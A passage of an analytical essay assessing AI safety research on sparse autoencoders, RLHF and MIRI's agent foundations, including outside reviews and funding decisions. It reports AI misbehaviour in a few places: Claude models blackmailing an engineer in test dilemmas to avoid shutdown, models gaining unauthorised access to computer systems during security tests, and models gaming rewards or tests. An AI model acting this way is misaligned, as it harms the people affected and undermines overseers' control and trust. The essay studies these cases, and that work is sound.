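Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda beneath the post for being open about the change of course. He then called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a "genius worship culture" for letting one approach dominate for so long. He noted that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda. That was before the SAE boom, so the omission deserves some credit as a forecast. His fuller case is harder to judge as a forecast because it came out two months after the DeepMind results. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that the field had failed because of a flawed basic assumption. It also said that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, when the team had only deprioritised basic research on SAEs.

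Most ambitious research falls short of its aims, so someone who doubts every agenda will usually be right. To tell foresight from general pessimism, we would want to know how the topics Hendrycks did include in 2021 have fared. He is also an outsider with a stake in the question, since he has long promoted other priorities for safety research.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the team was asking for usefulness too soon. He argued that asking how work will be useful within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. DeepMind's Rohin Shah replied that the great majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of AI, including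 its dangers.

Newton and Darwin are a selected sample, because we remember few of the people who were equally curious and found nothing. Their example shows that undirected research sometimes leads to major discoveries, but not how often, and a funder needs to know both. The DeepMind team conceded that demanding results early might mean missing breakthroughs. It wanted some of the field to keep doing basic science and claimed only that the next researcher should probably do work that has to show results early. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the field should do each kind of work, and neither has good data on this.

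Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda by comparing the change in interpretability to one that glassmakers went through in seventeenth-century Venice. He was not a hostile critic, having given the DeepMind team feedback on its post. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post from 2026, makes a sharper objection. It argues that interpretability methods require extra resources and must still compete with methods that don't use a model's internals. The research that survives will be whatever performs best, which may not be whatever produced understanding. This is a real risk if every proxy task is an engineering contest, but the DeepMind team also counts a successful prediction as a proxy task. A researcher predicts what will happen if she changes some part of a model, then makes the change and checks. Research that aims purely at understanding should be able to pass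 such a test.

### Explanations that merely look right

Méloux and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods, including SAEs, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using analyses common at the time, found apparent responses to pictures of people. A plausible explanation therefore isn't enough to show that a researcher has found something the model learned. She should at least check that the same method gives a worse explanation of an untrained network.

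Researchers can't normally check an SAE's latents against the true concepts in a language model, because nobody knows what those concepts are or whether there is a single true set. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. SAEs may do better or worse on real activations, but the result undermines the assumption that an SAE will find the right features if they exist.

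Explanations are also supposed to help people, but researchers seldom check whether they do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation involving people, and less than 1% of all the papers had actually run one. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, the largest earlier study of this kind covered only 300 papers.

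The figure of less than 1% is probably too low. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, more than three times as many as that figure would allow in Suh and colleagues' collection of 18,254. The two groups may have searched different literatures, but keyword filters also miss papers that use unexpected wording. Even 607 papers would be only 3% of the collection. Most of the user studies were also weak, often lacking a baseline or a placebo explanation, which is an uninformative explanation used to test whether people are reassured merely by being told something.

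These findings apply only indirectly to SAEs. Much of explainable AI is meant for users such as doctors and loan applicants, while SAE research is mostly for other researchers, and a tool that helps an expert find a fault doesn't need to make sense to the public. But whether experts understand as much as they think they do also needs testing.

### Back to single neurons

Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to popularise SAEs, didn't drop them. A June contribution to its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them "a valuable tool". The company's researchers were also building alternatives. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Kantamneni had earlier led one of the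 studies in which SAEs failed to beat ordinary classifiers.

The training again rewards reconstruction, but this time the builders also reported a practical comparison. AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the new tool outperformed the baselines. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* still criticizes the tool because the describing model can invent thoughts that the other model never had. The audit result suggests that the descriptions are useful overall, but it doesn't show that any particular description can be trusted.

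In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction much like DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that the tools are needed more, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down and reading their reasoning therefore catches less. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which its own models have misbehaved, since these inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. By contrast, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an incident at OpenAI that July, lists the AI agents'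 messages and written transcripts as its main sources of data. Outsiders rarely get to inspect the internals of a company's models, so this difference may be due more to access than to how useful interpretability is. Because access is limited, reports of how much interpretability helps in such cases come mainly from the people who built the tools.

Some insiders had also begun to question the reason for building SAEs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had believed in superposition and now argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence. He says the neurons in the early image model that did most to persuade people looked incoherent because of flaws in the network's design and weak tools. In later designs of the same size, trained on the same data, he finds that at least 99% of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a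 working hypothesis, but if he is right, researchers spent years on a problem that was much smaller than they thought.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, supports him with evidence from language models. One experiment used a model that sends each word through a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the subnetworks chosen for each word raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. But those figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but their number rose about twentyfold. A researcher who wants to follow everything a large model does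 on one word would still have a lot of neurons to read.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view of neurons by a different route. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day, tested whether this was useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had performed roughly the same, but neurons are already part of the model and need no separate training. SAE researchers had taken more than a year to run comparisons like this.

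### How much credit the insiders deserve

This history suggests that insiders don't simply defend their own work. DeepMind's team had its own SAEs to defend, and Kantamneni's group openly wanted SAEs to succeed, yet both published comparisons in which SAEs underperformed. Mosbach and colleagues were similarly frank about their field's limited influence on the most cited work in NLP. Outsiders such as Hendrycks had made the general case against interpretability, but insiders ran the experiments that could have supported or undermined SAEs, partly because they had the SAEs and knew how to test them fairly.

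The delay in comparing SAEs with linear probes counts against SAE researchers. Linear probes were familiar and needed little compute when Anthropic's researchers set off the SAE boom in late 2023, so somebody could have run the decisive comparisons within months. Enthusiasm probably contributed to the delay, since few people in the field had much reason to ask what the scores were worth while they kept improving. DeepMind's researchers could also change course fairly easily, because they could move to other projects without losing their jobs. A small organisation whose funding depends on one method might have been less candid.

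Researchers who frankly admit their disappointment and turn to other methods may also make the remaining literature less reliable, because people who still believe in SAEs will then write more of it. Some of those people will have good reasons for their belief, since SAEs have helped researchers find unexpected features of models, including a hidden goal in a blind audit. Readers will still have to allow for those who left, as in the model of entry.

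DeepMind's team asked how interpretability researchers could do the most good, and answered that their skills would transfer to other safety problems. That is sensible advice for people who already have the skills, but it doesn't answer the question that matters most to a funder, which is whether to train another hundred of them or spend the money on a different agenda. The grant reviewers Li studied were good at ranking applications within their own area but too generous to the area as a whole, and the same may be true of the DeepMind team. It could tell that SAEs were a poor investment within interpretability, but that gives little reason to trust its view of how much interpretability is worth.

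## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and whether it made AI safer

By 2023, most of the leading chatbots depended on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Several of the people who developed it were safety researchers, who hoped it would be a first step towards controlling AI systems more capable than people. Companies' adoption of RLHF is good evidence that it improves products, but not that it reduced the risk from advanced AI. The people who know the most about its effect on that risk have mostly worked on RLHF themselves.

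### How RLHF works

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. Developers begin with a language model already trained to predict text. In the first step, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons.

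In the second step, they train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r, to predict people's choices. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. If answer A scores one point higher, its predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

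In the third step, the language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises the average of

r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here π(x) is the probability the model now gives to answer x, π₀(x) is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, models often learn to write nonsense that scores well. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, an early critique, retells Christiano's story of a model that OpenAI rewarded for positive sentiment. The model treated wedding parties as the most positive subject and described one whatever the prompt.

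Comparisons also lose information about how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues imagine that type A answers are always worth 1, while type B answers are worth 10, but evaluators recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate them 0. Evaluators then choose A in 60% of comparisons, so the formula scores A about 0.4 points higher, although the evaluators' own ratings average 4 for B and 1 for A.

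By 2026 developers were combining RLHF with other kinds of training. An AI model can compare answers more cheaply than a person can, usually by checking them against written principles. In mathematics and programming, developers can often skip the comparisons and reward the model if its answer is correct or its program passes a set of tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, reports that AI companies have greatly expanded this last kind of training. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, most of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was still ordinary RLHF data from chats. The company has since added essays, stories and example conversations written by AI models.

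### What adoption tests

OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat had all been trained with RLHF by mid-2023. OpenAI and Anthropic employed people who had helped develop the method, so they may have chosen it partly out of attachment. That explanation is weaker for Meta. Collecting human comparisons is expensive, and a company that found them useless had good reason to stop paying for them. Adoption is therefore stronger evidence of usefulness than the citations to interpretability research were, because citing a paper takes almost no effort.

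The companies that adopted RLHF were testing whether people liked the answers. RLHF rewards human approval, so a model that learns to sound confident when it is wrong will score better if evaluators don't notice, and customers may be pleased with it too. Sales figures can't distinguish that failure from success. They also don't show how a much more capable model would act when nobody could check its work. Adoption could count against RLHF as safety research if the method made AI so profitable that companies built dangerous systems sooner.

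### Christiano's defence of his own work

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised the method, answered that charge in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was defending work he had done and led at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by their expected consequences, and to train the model towards the actions they rated highly. He expected problems with this, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But the remedies that interested him, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also required models to learn from scarce human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment,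 considered even the basic version impractical. He wanted to get it working so that people would work on the harder problems. He also thought researchers would learn more from watching RLHF fail in real systems than from arguing about how it might fail.

In the entry model's terms, Christiano joined with a higher estimate than most of his peers. He was right that RLHF could work, but his timetable for applying it to language models was too short by a factor of about 2.5. He also expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He called this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, because he could have let others develop RLHF later and meanwhile studied ideas that worked on small models.

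In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made a "wild" guess at the harm. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

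Some critics feared that RLHF would hide a model's bad behaviour without removing its cause. Christiano answered that researchers could still train models without RLHF to study such behaviour, and that developers would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He defended later work on RLHF less readily. He rejected any "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment, and asked for an argument in each case that the research addressed an important failure. He favoured, for example, work on models whose answers to users leave out information the models have.

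### The ten-billion-dollar objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was comparable to investing about $10 billion in making AI more capable. He guessed that most of that effect was due to RLHF.

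Christiano disputed that RLHF caused ChatGPT's success. He argued that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public hadn't noticed how much progress there had been. He thought OpenAI could have had a similar success by training the model to imitate good conversations. He also thought it very likely that someone else would have developed RLHF, and that the team that built ChatGPT would have used it, or something just as good, without him.

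Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. (Another commenter put the big technology companies' spending nearer $50 billion, which would make $10 billion a much larger share.) They still disagreed about timing. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building human-level AI.

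Habryka also recalled arguing for about two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano doubted the effect would be large because otherwise more commercially minded researchers would already have been working on RLHF. Christiano did write in his January defence that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", although he expected its importance to grow. Six months later, Casper and colleagues described it as the central method for fine-tuning the best language models. Habryka's forecast looks more accurate than Christiano's, but it was about products and doesn't show how soon companies would have adopted RLHF without Christiano.

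### What would have happened anyway

Nobody could observe a world in which safety researchers had not worked on RLHF, so both men looked for other comparisons. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained to imitate good answers and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was better, but only modestly. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also have differed in their earlier training. Average scores on ordinary tasks also may not reveal much about how a model behaves when users try to provoke it, and that behavior can determine whether a company is willing to risk selling it.

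Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became hostile towards some users in February 2023. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, treated it as an example of what companies would have sold without the technique, and judged it commercially unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that two earlier models trained without RLHF did not. So although Sydney shows that a company could fail without RLHF, a competent company might still have succeeded.

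Even perfect knowledge of when RLHF would otherwise have appeared wouldn't settle whether the work did good. Suppose Christiano and his colleagues brought it forward by t months, and that each month was worth b to safety research and did harm h by speeding up AI. The net effect was

t × (b − h)

If others would soon have done the same work, t is small, and both the benefit and the harm shrink. Someone who says RLHF was inevitable therefore can't excuse the harm on those grounds and still claim the full benefit. One commenter made a similar complaint and concluded that work that was bound to happen must have been neutral. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner.

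His defence therefore works only if b is larger than h. He had reason to think h was small, since his team did the work before RLHF mattered much commercially. But b depended on researchers using the head start to study harder problems, and he conceded that much of the follow-up work had to wait for larger models. That concession seems to damage his defence more than Habryka's $10 billion figure does, because it reduces b.

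### Ten problems that RLHF can't fix

Casper and his 31 co-authors published their survey of RLHF's flaws in July 2023. Most were at universities, including MIT, Harvard, Berkeley and ETH Zurich, and none listed a post at a company that trained the leading chatbots. But several had done research on learning from human preferences, so they were not complete outsiders.

They called a problem fundamental if fully overcoming it would take a method that no longer counted as RLHF. They admitted that the line was soft, and put ten problems on the far side of it:

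- People can't judge difficult work well, and models can mislead them. Good feedback is expensive, and feedback that is quick to give carries little information.
- A score can't easily represent one person's values, let alone a diverse society's. A reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correct data, and training hard against an imperfect reward model produces answers that exploit its errors.
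- Even with perfect rewards, a model may behave badly in situations unlike its training, and it may have an incentive to seek power.

Some of these already had experimental support. In one study the survey cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In several others, evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. The case for power-seeking relied more on theory.

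A survey of flaws selects for flaws, just as a funder's request for a field's best work selects for successes. Casper and colleagues didn't try to measure how much good RLHF had done, and they noted that many of the problems also affect other kinds of machine learning. They were less opposed to Christiano than the survey's title suggests. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post summarising the survey, quotes his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems.

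Developers have since worked around some of the limits of human judgement by using AI feedback and answers that can be checked. That fits the survey's definition of "fundamental", because they added methods other than RLHF. But a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, so models can still exploit errors in the reward. Anthropic now trains its models on a written constitution that describes how Claude should act and why. This makes the company's choice of values easier to inspect, but one document still has to serve everybody.

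Models also still behave badly in unfamiliar situations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error had given them internet access, so the incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

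### Alignment training that carries over

Kutasov and colleagues investigated a failure of this kind in Claude 4. In fictional dilemmas where the model acted for a company and could use tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. RLHF on chat conversations had been enough when models mostly chatted, but it didn't carry over when they acted on their own.

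They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF was even less effective, apparently because that model evaluated such situations poorly. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

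Yet models trained on these dilemmas did not improve on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The researchers got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations were much less like the tests, but they reduced misbehaviour just as much with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best on the audit. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

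In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. Examples of good conduct therefore don't fully determine what a model learns from them, which was one of Casper and colleagues' worries about reward models.

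Anthropic's staff produced this evidence about their own company's models, using tests the company had developed and training data that Claude had largely written. They had an interest in showing that their new training worked, but they also reported that the company's older approach, which they had helped to build, fell short. One of them, Jan Leike, took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021. Another, Samuel Marks, co-wrote the critical survey. The separate audit makes the favourable result more convincing, since a team that only wanted a low blackmail rate could have stopped at the first result of 1%.

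The researchers don't claim to have made Claude safe. They can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations, and they don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. Anthropic's interpretability team has since said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

The difference between passing a test and being safe matters for other reports of progress too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy, and succeeded with all ten. Anthropic still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to game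 such tests.

### Why the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader case for its models' safety. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that monitoring would probably catch much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is a form of self-evaluation because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

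Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave an outside view in October. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

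A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether or not RLHF has given it good values. The absence of catastrophes is therefore little evidence about the training until models become more capable, and by then catastrophes may be much harder to avoid. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

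METR's independence is open to question. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't act as a real check. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. These ties are a reason for caution about METR's conclusion that the risk was low, which Anthropic would have welcomed. They can't easily explain why METR also found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

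## Agent foundations and the 2016 outside review

METR could examine existing models, but agent foundations is about AI systems that nobody has built. Its results are mostly definitions and theorems, so an outside reviewer has much less to check. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned an unusually thorough review. The reviewers thought little of most of the work. Open Philanthropy still gave the organisation that produced it $500,000, and awarded it another $14 million over the next four years.

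### Odds on a digit of π

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its main work in 2013. Its researchers doubted that anyone could make a very capable AI safe without understanding how it reasons. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* identifies the most tractable part of the problem as designing an agent that would reliably pursue some set of goals, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Choosing the goals was a separate problem.

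Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty, which means being unsure whether something follows from what you already know. For example, nobody has computed the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of π, so it seems sensible to give the claim that it is a 5 a probability of about 10%. The standard rules of probability don't allow this. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. The definition of π implies all its digits, so anyone certain of the definition must give the claim a probability of either 1 or 0. Under these rules, a perfectly rational agent already knows the answer to every calculation. Real agents don't, and an AI has the same difficulty when it must predict what a long computer program will do.

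MIRI's researchers first worked on two requirements separately. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method that respects logical relations between claims. For example, a digit of π can't be both a 5 and a 3, so the probabilities of those two claims should never add up to more than 1, even before anyone has computed the digit. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method that learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it should assign the same probability to a distant digit being a 5 as to its being a 3. The simplest ways of meeting the two requirements conflicted, which MIRI found more interesting than either paper alone.

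Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI then met both requirements with a method called logical induction. It treats the probability of a claim as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and it sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the method kept pricing a bet on each digit being 5 at 20 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those bets and waiting for the computations to finish.

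### Why success would be hard to see

Nobody at MIRI expected to build an AI out of these algorithms, which are too slow to be practical. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He explained that MIRI's researchers used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would eventually help designers as probability theory does now, and that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first.

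If the research did have that effect, it might take decades to appear and would be hard to separate from everything else that had influenced AI in the meantime. Researchers could at least test sparse autoencoders against linear probes on the same task, but they had no such task for agent foundations.

Mathematical difficulty wasn't a reliable sign of success either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote before the review that the techniques people could eventually use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw complicated proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused. He may have been right, but then an outsider would have neither an impressive theorem nor a working program to judge the work by.

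### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to pick its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, both to learn what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have helped to write. Of the five results Open Philanthropy considered, four were on logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was on how a theorem-proving program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

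Christiano and three other advisers (Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four papers, with two advisers reviewing each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. The external reviewers judged how novel and difficult the results were, while the advisers also judged whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Everyone except the external reviewers and MIRI then met for a day to discuss their findings.

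MIRI chose the results itself, but the sample may still have been unflattering. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Open Philanthropy also left out a game theory paper that a leading AI conference had accepted. According to MIRI, it was the only submitted paper written for an academic audience. Soares had thought it more likely to please external reviewers than any of the papers they saw.

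### The verdicts and the grant

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers likened the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done considerably more. The comparison was damaging because MIRI was spending about $1.65 million a year. But it covered only the five results, and MIRI's staff had done other work in those 18 months.

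The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solving them would help but that progress would be difficult. One expected AI agents to reason mostly by rules of thumb, using logic only where it was useful, and doubted that MIRI's work on self-reference would apply to them. Open Philanthropy concluded that agent foundations had little potential compared with other research it might support, though it called this judgement "particularly tentative".

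Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and instead gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for making the smaller grant had little to do with the five results. Few people were qualified to judge the agenda, so the reviewers might be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to support it. MIRI had also drawn attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values when hardly anyone else was writing about it, had brought other people into the field, and had put a lot of staff time into the review. The staff who made the decision thought any annual figure between zero and $1.5 million was defensible.

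The grant illustrates why funding is weak evidence of a funder's opinion of the research. A donor who knew only that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI half a million dollars could easily have missed how sceptical Open Philanthropy was of MIRI's research.

### A forecast of bad reviews

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares beforehand how he expected the reviews to turn out. Soares warned that he hadn't thought hard about the probabilities, but he gave these for the external reviewers:

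| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One wasn't excited by the problem; another was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; another said it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
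| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

The forecasts were fairly good, although Soares had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. A reviewer found that the paper's proof didn't establish its main theorem, but thought the authors could repair it with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. The reviewer may also have missed something. When he or she asked why the paper hadn't tried a standard forecasting algorithm, Soares replied that the authors had constructed an example to show that algorithm failing.

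MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that was true, the bad reviews gave Open Philanthropy only weak evidence that MIRI hadn't made progress. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. If a reviewer would be unimpressed 95% of the time without progress and 80% of the time with it, one bad review lowers that probability only to 46%. If the 80% were 50% instead, the probability would fall to 34%.

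MIRI's prediction doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth, because a group making no progress could have predicted the same thing. A sceptical donor who commented on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post doubted that experts needed so much explanation, especially as some people involved in the review had worked with MIRI before. If experts did need it, donors would have to rely mainly on MIRI's own opinion of its work.

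MIRI (2016) did, however, call the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, and Soares agreed with nearly everything in the harsher review of *Asymptotic Convergence*. He maintained that the two logical uncertainty papers mattered because together they had led to logical induction. Outsiders could soon check that claim, since MIRI was about to publish logical induction.

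### Who was qualified to judge?

Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better and see more clearly how the work could help. Self-selection would explain the pattern equally well, and Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI. Four advisers are too few to show which explanation is right. Christiano was also optimistic only relative to the others. Another adviser doubted that MIRI's worries about self-reference would matter for practical AI, and cited Christiano's view in support.

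All four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches to safety based on it. With two other researchers, they had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out a rival list of problems in machine-learning terms. They were outsiders to agent foundations with a stake in a different agenda. A critic on an online forum later pointed out that Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have consulted similarly sceptical advisers, such as agent foundations researchers, before making a grant to OpenAI. Two of the advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

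Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano. The critic named eight other people who had contributed to MIRI's research forum, but three of them had joined MIRI since the review. Anyone who learned enough about agent foundations to judge it, and liked it, was quite likely to become an insider. A funder would have found very few reviewers who were both expert and independent.

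The advisers' background casts more doubt on their verdict on relevance than on the verdict on progress. Whether logical uncertainty would matter to future AI depended largely on how people would build that AI, and machine-learning researchers had an obvious reason to expect it to involve machine learning. But the external reviewers, who had no part in choosing between safety agendas, weren't much more impressed by most of the papers than the advisers were. The critic's complaint about OpenAI is strong even if both grant amounts were justified, because a funder that questions one agenda more closely than another will tend to underrate the one it questions more.

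### A favourable review and larger grants

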